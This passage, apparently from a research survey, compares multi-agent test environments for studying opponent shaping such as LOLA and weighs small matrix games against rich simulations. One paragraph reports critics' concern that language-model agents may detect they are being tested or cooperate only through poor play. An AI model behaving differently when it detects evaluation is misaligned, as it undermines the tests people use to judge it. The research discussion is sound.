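| Candidate | What it adds | Main weakness | Size or cost | Shaping shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Competing cooperative outcomes, unlike rewards | No temptation to defect | One two-by-two table | LOLA partners coordinate, but no test with a fresh learner |
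| Matrix games with 3 to 5 players | Larger groups, co-players that learn | Incentives change with group size | 100,000 rounds per trial | Yes, most clearly with three players |
| Negotiation game | Continuous bids, many possible divisions | Weak temptation, fixed opponents in the test | 1 hour | No |
| Commons Harvest Open | Seven players, images, greedy strangers | Guarding removes options | 24 hours | No |
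| SocialJax | Nine games with incentive checks | Six show no gain from defecting on cooperators | 3 hours per billion steps in the Coin Game | No shaping method tried |
| Manitokan task | Hidden benefits | Fully cooperative | Up to 7 days on two ordinary processor cores | LOLA trained, influence not measured |
| InvestESG, retuned | Unlike roles, more than two players | Selfish agents overspend, companies share a network | 100 steps per episode | No |

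No candidate passes every test, and the only clear evidence of shaping beyond two players comes from the simplest games in the list.

### Simple games or rich ones

Defenders of small games can point to what researchers have learned from them. Exact solutions showed that shapers that extort naive learners can end up cooperating with each other, and that LOLA's update depends on how a network encodes its policy. Nobody could have isolated either result in Commons Harvest. Khan and colleagues, who pushed hardest for larger environments, still call repeated matrix games a "fruitful playground" for discovering strategies such as tit-for-tat.

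Critics reply that researchers learn little about deployed agents from one more prisoner's dilemma, especially when the agents are built on language models. Such a model has encountered the game in its training data, responds to how the game is worded, may detect that it is being tested and may cooperate only because it plays badly. The critics don't expect large simulations to solve this, because experimenters can't easily separate willingness to cooperate from general skill in them. Some would rather measure separate properties of an agent, such as how well it models a partner, whether it keeps commitments and how easily others exploit it, each in many different tasks. They would then use whole games to check predictions made from those measurements.

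The points about wording and memorised games matter little for small networks trained from scratch, because they haven't been trained on text. The point about generalisation applies to all agents, and the evidence is mixed. LOLA's cooperation often disappeared when the method was applied to neural networks, but the step from extortion to cooperation reappeared in sampled games and in agents that adapt through memory.

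Both sides also tend to treat a game's size and its strategic variety as the same thing. Bach or Stravinsky has only four cells, but it exposes a failure that can't be seen in the Coin Game, which has neural networks and moving pieces. InvestESG simulates eight agents and a century of weather, and researchers had to simplify it before they could tell whether it was a social dilemma. Most of the missing features fit into small games. Rewards that differ between players, a third player, and hidden gifts each need a few extra rules.

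It therefore makes sense to add one feature at a time and write down a prediction before each step. An experimenter might start with a shaper that leads naive learners to its preferred concert in Bach or Stravinsky, predict how often it will succeed when it doesn't know the learner's rewards, and then run the same agents in the modified Coin Game. If the prediction fails, only a few things have changed, and the experimenter can test each separately. Starting in Commons Harvest would make a failure harder to explain, because it could come from the images, the seven players, the zapping, the bare bushes or the shaping method.
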